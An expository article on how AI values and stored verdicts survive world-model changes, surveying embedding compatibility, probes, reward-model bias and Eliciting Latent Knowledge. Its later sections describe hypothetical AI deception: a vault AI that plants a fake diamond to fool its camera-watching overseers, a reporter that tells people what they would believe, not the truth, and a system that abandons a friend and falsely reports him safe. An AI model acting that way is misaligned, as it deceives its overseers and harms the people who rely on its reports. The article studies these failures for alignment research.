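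Another commenter therefore argued that nobody should impose a method of translation from outside. People often discover that something they valued isn't real, and in this view the AI should learn how they cope, especially the ways of coping they approve of on reflection. Wentworth accepted much of this but still expected a general method for finding counterparts to be possible, provided it reported an error when none existed. De Blanc's method can't report such an error. If every state in the old model includes the mood of the ghosts, each column of $\phi$ has to map a new state to some blend of happy and unhappy ghosts. If the ghosts never affect anything observable, the method could easily swap the two, as with the ring and the pebble.

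A review posted beneath *The Pointers Problem* suggests treating the person as someone who is still learning. She starts with a loose basic model, which defines what she values, and many hypotheses about the details. Each hypothesis comes with its own map back to the basic model, so her reward function applies whichever one is true. This explains how a person can have values in terms of a model that she may later correct. But somebody still has to write the basic model and the maps. The basic model also never changes, so a value that doesn't fit into it can't be represented. The reviewer leaves open what should happen when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ in what she values.

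A more optimistic objection is that a capable AI will learn what English words mean, so people can pick out the right variable by naming it. This looks stronger now than it did in 2020, because language models handle ordinary words well. Wentworth answered that understanding a request doesn't make a system act on it. An AI that gets its reward when someone presses a button may know exactly what that person means by a fusion generator and still provide a design with side effects the person won't notice until after pressing the button. But this argument is about motivation, and it doesn't rebut the objection as a point about translation. Another commenter answered more directly that an AI's concept of a fusion generator might be an efficient abstraction that leaves out the safety features people take for granted, in which case naming it would work for familiar designs but fail for new ones.

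### Translations that settle moral questions

Sometimes the old concept has several good counterparts in the new model, and choosing between them is a value judgement. The diamond maker's atomic model has one kind of carbon atom. The nuclear model distinguishes carbon-12, with six neutrons, from carbon-14, with eight. Both have six protons and form the same bonds, so a crystal of either has the structure of diamond. But carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen. Someone who wanted diamond because it lasts has a reason to exclude carbon-14, while someone who only wanted the crystal structure for a short experiment doesn't. The diamond maker can't learn which of these people wrote its goal by studying more physics.

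The same thing happens with "person". Suppose an AI's new model describes minds by their parts and abilities, such as the size of the frontal cortex, planning, empathy and language with nested clauses. People mostly apply "person" to human beings, who have a large frontal cortex and all three abilities. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex, some ability to plan and some empathy, but no such language. Even if the model has all these facts right, whoever redefines "person" in its terms has to decide whether chimpanzees count, and so how much the AI should care about them. A programmer could make that decision without noticing, thinking she was only updating a definition.

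De Blanc's map would place a chimpanzee somewhere between the old categories "person" and "animal", according to how well each one predicts what the chimpanzee does next. If the weights were 0.3 for "person" and 0.7 for "animal", and the old reward function gave 1 for helping a person and 0 for helping an animal, helping a chimpanzee would be worth 0.3. But hardly anyone thinks that a creature's moral importance depends on how well the word "person" predicts its behaviour. Natural latents might show that any good model has to contain both "human" and "chimpanzee", but they wouldn't settle whether the old label "person" covers one or both.

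The AI could ask its programmers how to translate its reward function, but only if it can identify them in its new model. If its old model described a programmer as something made of carbon atoms and its new one contains only quantum fields, the AI must translate "programmer" before it can ask them.

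## Carrying stored vectors over to a new network

De Blanc's method needs a list of states for each model, and a neural network doesn't provide one. Suppose the family's message assistant stores each labelled case as an embedding with a verdict attached. Its world model changes when the developers replace the encoder. The old vectors stay in the store, but the new encoder arranges its vectors differently, and the assistant has to compare the new vectors with the old ones.

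Take embeddings with only two numbers. The old encoder maps the toddler case to (1, 0), and the new encoder maps the same text to (0, 1). A common way to compare embeddings is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here it is (1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (1 × 1) = 0. The assistant treats the toddler case as unrelated to itself, although nobody has changed a word of it.

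Worse, the old encoder may have put the employee case at (0, 1). The new encoder's vector for a message identical to the toddler case then exactly matches the stored vector for the employee case, so the assistant refuses to tell a parent where her toddler is. Both encoders work correctly, since each places the two cases at right angles and the new one has only swapped the axes.

*Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured this failure in face recognition. The researchers trained one encoder on half of a collection of celebrity photographs and a second on all of it. The first encoder identified the right person in 59.3% of searches. When they used the second encoder for the queries but kept the first encoder's stored vectors, accuracy fell to 0.0%. *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of embeddings from about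 1,700 vision models, notes that even a different random start can make two networks' vectors incompatible.

The failure is sometimes only partial. In another of Shen's tests, on recognising people across photographs, search quality fell from 42.9% to 26.7%, which a developer could mistake for the result of a mediocre encoder. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) even found three text encoders, all built on the same older network, whose raw vectors matched the right text at least 99% of the time without translation.

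The available remedies depend on what the developers kept:

| Remedy | What must still exist |
|---|---|
| Encode every case again | The raw record of every case |
| Learn a map from paired anchors | The old vectors, and some inputs that have both an old and a new vector |
| Describe cases by their similarity to anchors | The old vectors of the cases and the anchors, and the anchors' raw records |
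| Train the new encoder to be compatible | The old vectors, the old encoder's final layer and suitable training data |
| Translate without pairs | Tens of thousands of old vectors, and text of roughly the same kind |

### Raw records and anchors

Re-encoding every stored example with the new network is the most reliable remedy, and it raised accuracy in Shen's face search to 76.9%. Shen and colleagues wanted to avoid it because a photo service may hold billions of images, but re-encoding a few thousand family messages takes very little computing. Owners of large stores can re-encode in stages, and *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) scores methods by their average performance as the re-encoded share grows. Until re-encoding is finished, the store contains both old and new vectors, so the two still have to be comparable.

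Re-encoding can still change which cases match, as happened with the navy socks.

Suppose the family has deleted its old messages, but the developers can still run the old encoder. They can put any sentences through both encoders and use the resulting pairs of vectors as anchors. Let the columns of $X$ be the anchors' old vectors and the columns of $Y$ their new ones, in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings the old vectors closest to the new ones:

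$$R^* = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert RX - Y \rVert_F^2, \qquad R^* = UV^\top \ \text{ where } \ YX^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The norm adds up the squared differences between all the entries. The factorisation on the right is the singular value decomposition, which standard software computes.

With the toddler and employee cases as anchors, $R^*$ swaps the two axes, and the developers can apply the same swap to every other stored vector. With only the toddler case as an anchor, a quarter turn fits just as well, but it sends the employee case to (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0). In general, an encoder with 768 dimensions needs 768 independent anchors to rule out every such alternative. Anchors don't need verdicts, so the developers can easily collect enough of them while the old encoder still runs. If its supplier has withdrawn it, they can use as anchors only the inputs for which they kept both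 the raw record and the old vector.

A rotation preserves every angle between the old cases' vectors, so it also preserves how similar the cases are under the old encoder. If those similarities differ under the new encoder, no rotation will fit all the anchors. A looser map may fit better but can distort the old similarities, so *λ-Orthogonality Regularization* uses a nearly orthogonal map. *FastFill* (2023) learned a transformation for old image vectors and beat two methods based on compatible training by about 10% before re-encoding any images.

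Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a map altogether. They choose anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and replace the embedding $e_x$ of each input with a list of its similarities to them:

$$r_x = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_k})\big)$$

Suppose the old encoder puts a message at (0.8, 0.6), and the new one swaps the axes, putting it at (0.6, 0.8). The message's similarities to the toddler and employee anchors are still 0.8 and 0.6, provided that the anchors are also re-encoded with the new encoder.

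This method assumes that changing the encoder preserves the angles between vectors. Moschella and colleagues tested it on two published sets of word vectors, using 300 random anchors and about 20,000 words. Nothing matched when they compared the raw vectors. When they compared the similarity lists, a word's nearest match in the other set was usually the word itself. But judging by the average overlap they report, the two sets shared only five or six of a word's ten nearest neighbours. The neighbours matter more for a case base, because the assistant has to find the old cases closest to a message that nobody has judged.

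They also trained text classifiers on one encoder's output and then switched the encoder without retraining. The scores below combine precision and recall, and higher is better:

| Task | Same encoder | New encoder, raw vectors | New encoder, anchor similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 88.1 | 21.5 | 75.9 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 97.4 | 7.0 | 80.5 |
| Reviews, coarse rating | 85.1 | 49.6 | 72.4 |
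| Reviews, fine rating | 48.9 | 19.0 | 33.2 |

The anchors recovered much of the loss, though the encyclopedia result varied widely between runs. The fine-grained rating task still lost about a third of its score, while the other tasks lost 14% to 17%. This suggests that verdicts that depend on fine distinctions may carry over less well.

### Making the new encoder compatible

Developers who are still training the new encoder can make it fit the old vectors. Shen and colleagues tried penalising the new encoder for placing an image far from where the old encoder put it, but search accuracy was only 0.5%.

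Their own method reuses the old encoder's classifier, the final layer that turned its vectors into people's names. They froze that layer and trained the new encoder $\phi$ to work with it as well as with a new classifier:

$$L = L(w_{\text{new}}, \phi;\, T_{\text{new}}) + \lambda\, L(w_{\text{old}}, \phi;\, T_{\text{old}})$$

Each term on the right measures the errors the classifier $w$ makes in naming the people in a training set $T$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old classifier counts. Accuracy with the old vectors still in the store rose from 59.3% to 67.2%. Extending the old classifier to people who appeared only in the new training data raised it to 70.7%.

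When the basic compatible encoder was used to re-encode everything, accuracy was 73.9%, three points below an encoder trained without the compatibility constraint. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) criticises such methods for making the new encoder worse at telling things apart so that it fits imperfect old vectors. This could matter for stored verdicts. If the old encoder hardly distinguished teenagers from toddlers, fitting its vectors may make the new one worse at telling them apart.

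Shen and colleagues also trained a chain of three encoders, each trained to be compatible only with the one before it. The first scored 22.6% on its own vectors. With those vectors still in the store, the second scored 39.0% and the third 36.1%, so the stored vectors remained usable after two updates, though the benefit was slightly smaller after the second. Compatibility failed in some other tests, including one where the old and new encoders were trained with very different losses.

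### Translating without pairs

Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, needs neither the old encoder nor any raw record of the stored cases. For each encoder, one small network carries vectors into a shared space and another carries them out again. Training has several goals:

- A second set of networks, which learns to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail.
- A vector translated to the other encoder's space and back should end up where it started.
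- A vector that goes into the shared space and returns to its own encoder's space should also come back unchanged.
- Two vectors should be as similar after translation as they were before.

When they removed the round-trip goal or the similarity goal, accuracy fell to zero.

Jha and colleagues trained on a million vectors from each encoder, all from questions and Wikipedia text. The nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right text for 82% to 100% of translated vectors, depending on the pair of encoders. For one pair, accuracy was 92% with a million old vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. A family's case base is far too small for this, although the developers could add any other vectors they had kept from the same encoder. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations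 for the same purpose.

The method weakens the privacy reason for deleting raw records. Jha and colleagues used translated vectors alone to recover some information about as many as 80% of a sample of company emails. A family that deletes its messages but keeps the vectors may therefore lose the best remedy without gaining much privacy.

### Evidence that networks converge

Translation without pairs can work only if the two encoders already arrange their contents in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are becoming more alike in this sense, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They think the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, for three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours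 simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those which solved more tasks were more alike. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured how many nearest neighbours the two had in common. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. However, the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, so if each model listed ten neighbours, fewer than two on average would appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

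Two text encoders should agree more than that, since they read the same words. But the mathematical part of the argument assumes that each kind of data captures everything about the underlying events. Huh and colleagues discuss a counterexample from a reviewer, who asked how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech. Many concepts in value judgements are similarly abstract.

Jha and colleagues regard their translations as compelling evidence for the stronger hypothesis that developers can learn the shared structure without any paired examples. Their results support this for ordinary English text, but others doubt the wider claim. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes up a challenge from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and suggests that some of the measured agreement may be chance correlation, which becomes more likely as networks grow. *The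 Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings of different kinds of data share structure, but finds no good reason to conclude that they approach some underlying truth.

Carrying stored vectors over also depends on how the two networks' representations are related. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", which leaves the kind of transform open. If it is a rotation, several hundred anchors can carry a case base over. If it is an elaborate nonlinear function, many different functions could fit the same anchors and still differ everywhere between them. The theorem about natural latents doesn't specify the kind of transform either.

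### Probes and steering directions

Developers also store directions in a network's internal space. A concept probe is a vector $w$, learned from labelled examples, whose dot product $w \cdot e$ is large when the network's internal vector $e$ contains the concept. Developers add a steering direction $v$ to $e$ to push the network's output towards a concept.

Neither keeps its meaning if the axes change. In the two-number example, a probe at (1, 0) gives the toddler case a 1 under the old encoder and a 0 under the new one. If the new vectors are $e' = Ae$ for an invertible matrix $A$, then

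$$w' = (A^{-1})^\top w, \qquad v' = Av$$

The two formulas agree when $A$ is a rotation, but otherwise they can differ. For example, if $A$ adds the second number to the first, a steering direction of (1, 0) stays the same, while a probe direction of (1, 0) becomes (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away. If one direction was used both to detect a concept and to steer towards it in the old network, the new network may need two separate directions.

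In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that several networks share. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's internal state as a few active features from a large dictionary. Four language models, each with about a billion parameters, shared one dictionary but had their own encoders and decoders. On average, the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did.

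The inputs that activate a feature carried over between models better than the feature's effect on the output. Ognev and colleagues generated labels for the features automatically and scored them in each model. Three scores for how well a label fitted the feature's activity correlated at about 0.92 between models, but a fourth, for the feature's effect on the output, correlated at only 0.37. In further tests, steering with a shared feature pushed every model towards the same concept, but features that only detected particular tokens had no steering effect. They write that their results "do not establish latent-level causal equivalence". Only 17% of the features in the dictionary had a shared label that was clear in at least one model.

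They also attached an instruction-trained version of one model to the frozen dictionary, which reconstructed that model's states as well as a dictionary made specially for it. On six features they examined closely, this model and two other added models responded to much the same text as the original four, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.99. This is encouraging for labels, but each added model got a freshly trained encoder and decoder, so the result doesn't show that an old probe would keep working if developers left it in place during further training. One instruction-trained model is also a small sample.

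Jha and colleagues ran a test that is more like moving a probe. They translated embeddings from one encoder, Granite, into the embedding space of another, GTE, and compared them with GTE's own embeddings of topic names. For tweets, the nearest topic was correct 32% of the time, compared with 34% for genuine GTE embeddings. For medical records, the ten nearest disease descriptions included a correct one 36% of the time, compared with 100% for genuine GTE embeddings.

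A probe may keep working even when the world model predicts badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, simulated a cart balancing a pole. They gave the controller the true state of the cart but added noise to its predictions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, while the controller performed worse and worse. In another version, they scrambled the state with a reversible nonlinear function. Linear probes then did badly even without noise, although nonlinear probes could recover the full state. A message assistant could likewise recognise a private message but fail to predict that it will appear on the kitchen tablet.

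### Good averages and rare cases

Accuracy over a whole store can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Jha and colleagues' translator from Granite to GTE had trained only on the questions and Wikipedia text, and they tested it on other material too:

| Text | Mean cosine similarity to the right vector | Right text ranked first | Average rank of the right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 of 8,192 |
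| Tweets | 0.85 | 95% | 1.3 of 800 |
| Medical records | 0.85 | 8% | 346 of 8,192 |

Cosine similarity hardly changed while accuracy fell sharply. A rival method tested on the Wikipedia text also had a mean similarity of 0.85, but it never ranked the right text first. Presumably GTE gives almost any two texts a high similarity. The medical result of 8% is less bad than it looks, because the right record ranked in about the top 4% on average, and choosing a neighbouring record does no harm if it has the same verdict.

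A small translation error can change the verdict when a message lies almost equally close to two stored cases with different verdicts. Suppose a teenager's message lies 44 degrees from the toddler case and 46 degrees from the employee case, so the assistant follows the toddler case. If translation turns the message's vector 2 degrees towards the employee case, that case becomes the nearer one and the verdict changes, even though the cosine similarity between the translated vector and the correct one is 0.9994. A message 10 degrees from the toddler case would keep its verdict even after an error of 30 degrees, which lowers the similarity to 0.87. A developer who looked only at the similarities would therefore worry about the second message, although only the first message's verdict changed.

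This is harder to notice when the affected cases are rare. If 1% of a store resembles the medical records and the rest resembles Wikipedia, overall accuracy is 94.1% instead of 95%. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their averages give little weight to rare tokens. Shen and colleagues first defined compatibility strictly, requiring the new encoder to do at least as well as the old one on every pair of images. They replaced this definition with average accuracy because nobody can check every pair in a large collection, but someone could check every pair in a case base of a few hundred verdicts.

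The choice of anchors matters for the same reason. Moschella and colleagues advise taking anchors from every class in a classification task. For the message assistant, the anchors should come from both sides of each distinction that a verdict depends on, such as medical messages about teenagers and about toddlers. A random sample of 300 family messages may contain neither kind.

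## Keeping the raw records and learning again

Developers who still have the raw records can re-encode them for retrieval, but they can also discard everything the old system learned and train the new system on the original recordings and verdicts. They then don't have to map the old world model onto the new one, because the new system never uses the old descriptions, though it still has to learn what each verdict was about.

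### Interpreting old observations afresh

Now that the household robot can tell worn shirts from clean ones, its entry "black shirt: closet" may or may not cover the worn ones. The robot can't tell from the entry alone, but it might be able to if it had also kept videos of the ten occasions the entry was based on. If three of the shirts came off the back of a chair after a day's wear, and the owner hung those in the closet too, then the entry covers worn shirts. If all ten came straight from the laundry, both readings remain possible, but the robot can at least tell that it has never seen her deal with a worn shirt.

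This is roughly the rebinding that Soares suggested. He thought that a system's method for inferring a world model might also infer a description of whatever a label applies to. The system would have to do five things:

1. Keep each observation together with its verdict.
2. Learn a better world model from all its sense data, old recordings included.
3. Describe each old scene in the new model's terms.
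4. Find the thing in that description that the verdict was about.
5. Learn a reward function from the result, or put the result in a case base.

Storage handles step 1, and machine learning has workable methods for steps 2, 3 and 5. Nobody has a procedure for step 4 that reliably finds the right thing. A video of a shirt going into the closet also shows a hanger, a time of day, cotton fibres and a woman in a hurry. Similarly, suppose the diamond maker's programmers had kept laboratory measurements of real samples along with their scores. An agent using the nuclear model would find many six-proton nuclei in every high-scoring sample. It would also find a rigid lattice, a hard surface and a technician who entered a large number, and any of these could explain the high scores.

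In practice, developers leave step 4 to training. They give a neural network the raw record and the verdict, and training adjusts the network until something inside it predicts the verdict. Training nearly always finds such a predictor, but the developers may not know what it is.

### A chain of updates

Armstrong argues that a system should go back to the original examples even if it can translate its reward function at every update. His example again uses red cubes and blue eggs, the only objects a sorting robot meets during training. The robot can see only colour, and its reward function counts red things. Later, the robot meets objects with other combinations of colour and shape, and it learns to see shape.

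Suppose the new objects come first. The robot still sees only colour, so it gives a red egg 1 and a blue cube 0. When it learns to see shape, it looks for a simple reward function that agrees with all its scores so far, and "red" is the obvious one. If it returns to the training data instead, "red" and "cube" fit equally well:

| Object | Verdict in training data | Robot's score before it sees shape | "Red" | "Cube" |
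|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue egg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red egg | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue cube | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each update was a natural refactoring, but together they settled a question that no person had answered. Nobody ever judged a red egg; the robot made up that score when it couldn't see shape, and then used it as evidence. The order of the updates also matters. If the robot had learned to see shape before it met any red eggs, "red" and "cube" would both still have been possible explanations when the first one arrived.

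Developers can easily build such a chain by accident, by training each new reward model to match the last one's scores or by letting a message assistant save its own decisions as precedents alongside the family's. Marking which verdicts in the store came from people would let developers start again from those.

If the programmer meant "red" all along, the chain gives the right answer, and going back to the raw records only raises a needless doubt. That doubt is easy to resolve if somebody can answer a question about one red egg, whereas a wrong answer from the chain would go unnoticed.

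Going back to the data reveals its ambiguity but doesn't resolve it. Soares retells a parable about a classifier trained to spot tanks hidden in woods. The photographers took the pictures of empty woods on a sunny day and the pictures with tanks on a cloudy one. The classifier did very well on unseen pictures from those two days but badly on pictures taken later, because it had learned to measure brightness. The same photographs would still fit both explanations, tanks and brightness, so which one a better network learned from them would depend on the network.

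### Identical comparisons, different values

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting model affects the reward model's values.

They ask a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score many one-word answers or, in the full version of the method, every word and word fragment in its vocabulary. The ranking shows which answers the model scores highly, including some that may never have appeared in its training comparisons. In earlier work, this method ranked "Love" first for a model built on Google's Gemma and "Freedom" first for one built on Meta's Llama, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

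For the new study, Christian and colleagues asked ten leading open reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, 54 versions of the question, half of them about the best thing and half about the worst. The answers came from a psychologists' dictionary of two groups of words. "Agency" words are about individual goals, such as *freedom*, *success* and *ability*, and "communion" words are about relationships, such as *love*, *family* and *friendship*.

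When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When the question was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. For bell-shaped data, this means a random value from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

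Among the ten highest-scoring answers from the whole vocabulary that the models shared, the Gemma models had an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they also favoured love and compassion, but less exclusively.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The Llama models ranked authority words higher for both questions, which looks more like a tendency to use those words than approval of authority.

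These ten models differ in training method, data and size as well as in starting point. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore checked the language models themselves, before any reward training. They found the same pattern in the probabilities that a small Gemma and a small Llama assigned to agency and communion words, in both the instruction-following and the original pretrained versions.

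To find the biggest differences between two language models, they gave each word the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that Gemma answers with the word and $q$ is the probability that Llama does. If these are 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 0.48. The first factor keeps out junk. A word fragment with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a large ratio, but its score is almost zero. They compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair. The gap generally grew with model size.

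The best evidence comes from reward models trained for the study. Some started from a Llama with 3 billion parameters and others from a Gemma with 2 billion, and both were trained on the same comparisons with the same settings and Bradley-Terry loss. One set of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. Others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

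In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps. The Gemma model came to score *choice* higher and *neighbors* lower, while the Llama model moved towards *families* and away from *accuracy*. Then the rankings settled, with the gap still open. Across all the runs, the amount of data mattered more than its source:

| Starting models | Comparisons | Gap after training |
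|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Open, but more data helped |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mitigated |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another group | over 630,000 | Still striking |

The model Christian and colleagues tested from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, preferred communion even more strongly than Gemma did. Its gap with the others didn't narrow during the Skywork training and may have widened. The models in the last row were trained with a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text. They suggest that this method may also preserve the language model's values, so we can't conclude from that row that 630,000 comparisons would fail with ordinary training.

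The controlled runs also have limits. They used small models, and the plot of the gap during training covers answers to only one question. The researchers also trained with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a comparatively small set of additions to them. Adjusting every weight might have removed more of the difference. Still, the runs rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the Llama and Gemma models had learned from different people's preferences.

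The result makes sense because comparisons constrain the scores of the things people compared, and the network fills in the rest from what it learned earlier. For example, a person's preference between two explanations of a spreadsheet error reveals very little about how they value love and freedom. Refactoring the world model likewise leaves the reward function unconstrained wherever the old examples don't apply.

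This suggests that keeping the raw records may not preserve the values. A family's case base might hold a few hundred verdicts, far fewer than the 100,000 or so comparisons needed to bring Llama and Gemma closer together. If the developers switch to a different base model and train it on the same verdicts, the new assistant may agree with the old one about every message the family has ruled on but disagree about others. Christian and colleagues measured scores for single words and didn't test decisions like these, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. They do conclude that choosing a base model is as much a choice of values as of performance.

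### What is so and what a person would say

Training on human answers carries another danger, which gets worse as the system's world model improves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes it with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

The vault has a camera and many locks, sensors and machines. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after any series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video should look best to them. But a plan that ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal looks just as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

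If the AI correctly predicts that the camera will show a fake, its world model must represent the swap somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a second output that draws on the same internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. They hope it will still answer correctly when people can't tell.

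Two very different reporters would pass this training. One is a direct translator. If the AI's world model records what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and checks whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The other is a human simulator, which uses the video and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happened | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
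|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief left a perfect copy | A diamond | No | Yes |

Only the last row distinguishes the human simulator from the direct translator, and the developers can't use it in training because the people who label the data would label it incorrectly. If the developers included it by accident, the human simulator would match the incorrect label, and training would penalize the direct translator for its correct answer.

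In the terms of Soares's proposal, the label "diamond on the pedestal" now refers to how things look to the person who wrote it. A crude world model may represent people's beliefs too poorly to include this interpretation as a candidate, but a better model can include it. The original data fits both this interpretation and the intended one, so going back to that data doesn't help the system choose between them.

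The family's message assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its developers kept old messages along with the mother's answers to the question "Did only Dad see this?" Her answers were all correct because the family hadn't yet put the tablet in the kitchen. The tablet is there now and shows everything in the father's inbox, which the new assistant knows but the mother doesn't. The assistant will answer no if it has learned to report who saw a message, but yes if it has learned to predict her answers. If it says yes, she'll keep sending private messages that appear on the kitchen tablet.

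Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate the two reporters. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then labels the result, since she knows what she did. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and she exploits number 9. Someone who watches the video may check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that gives this viewer's answer is then wrong in training, as the developers want. But a reporter that gives the answer of an extremely thorough person, who checks all hundred, still passes. It fails later, when the AI finds a trick that no person would think of.

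Another idea was to favour reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator's answer is yes in both the first and last rows of the table. ARC's *ELK prize results* points out that a reporter could get that bonus by varying its answers at random. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it didn't know how to do direct translation.

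### Proofs and experiments since then

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable according to the agent's own beliefs. In their setup, an evaluator rewards the agent whenever its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. They call an agent that always gives that guess an evaluation simulator.

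Their first result on this covers evaluators whose mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn. Suppose an evaluator always mistakes one kind of glass for diamond, and this happens in 5 of 100 training cases. An agent that correctly identifies every stone earns 95 rewards, while the simulator earns all 100. So any agent that gets the highest possible reward must be the simulator. Random mistakes wouldn't have this effect, because no agent could predict them.

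The other result assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, so the honest agent and the simulator earn the same reward in training. If the training method doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another, it may produce either.

This result shows only that such training can't guarantee honesty, which is a weaker claim than the word "impossibility" in the title suggests. Real training methods favour some solutions over others. The Llama and Gemma experiments show that a network's starting point can strongly influence what it learns from the same data, and that influence could favour honest answers or simulated ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They note that if the agent's ontology differs, it may be hard even to define an honest answer.

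Some experiments are encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026) recounts work by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" language models, which researchers use to test methods for extracting hidden knowledge. Linear probes recovered correct answers from the models' internal states even when the models' outputs were wrong. A system that gives a wrong answer may therefore still contain the right one. But if people label a probe's training examples, and label only cases they understand, the probe could learn to detect what people would say rather than what is true.

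*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's stated belief matches the one behind its other responses. The researchers inferred each model's underlying belief about a case from a large number of its outputs, then asked the model directly for the event's probability. For the best models, the direct answer recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but weaker models did significantly worse. This makes it easier to find out which beliefs a capable model will act on. But consistency doesn't rule out a human simulator, because a model that predicted human opinion in all its responses would also be consistent.

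*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes that developers tell the model during training how good the oversight is, on a range from poor to good. When they deploy the model, they ask it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. Stored examples would suit this approach if each verdict came with a note of how much the person could see. The approach is weakest at deployment, because no ideal evaluator supplied any of the training data. The model has to extrapolate from good human evaluators to a perfect one, and it might instead answer as it would for the extremely thorough person from the vault.

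### What a recording leaves out

With a better world model, an agent can find things in old observations that nobody noticed when they were made. Friedl and colleagues recount how astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and rough position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle then found it with a telescope in 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. This is a reason to keep sensor data that people can't interpret. The same paper describes a drone with a laser scanner whose raw output means nothing to its human operator, but an AI could use it to infer the shapes of nearby objects.

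But a new world model can only learn from what the records contain. If the owner decides which shirts are clean enough by smelling them, a silent video may show her lifting a shirt to her face but won't contain the smell. Two shirts that look identical will then have different verdicts for no visible reason, however good the new model is. Adding a sensor helps only with future examples. Christiano and colleagues also consider adding cameras that watch one another to their vault, but they don't like the idea of needing more and more equipment to protect the diamond from the AI itself.

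Verdicts that people gave under false beliefs are a harder problem, because a more accurate reconstruction of events can make the result worse. Soares imagines an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can leave him somewhere dangerous and use what it saves to improve the operator's life. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it.

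| What the system did | What the operator believed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Took the friend to safety | My friend is safe | Good |
| Abandoned the friend and spent the savings on the operator | My friend is safe, and my life is better | Better |

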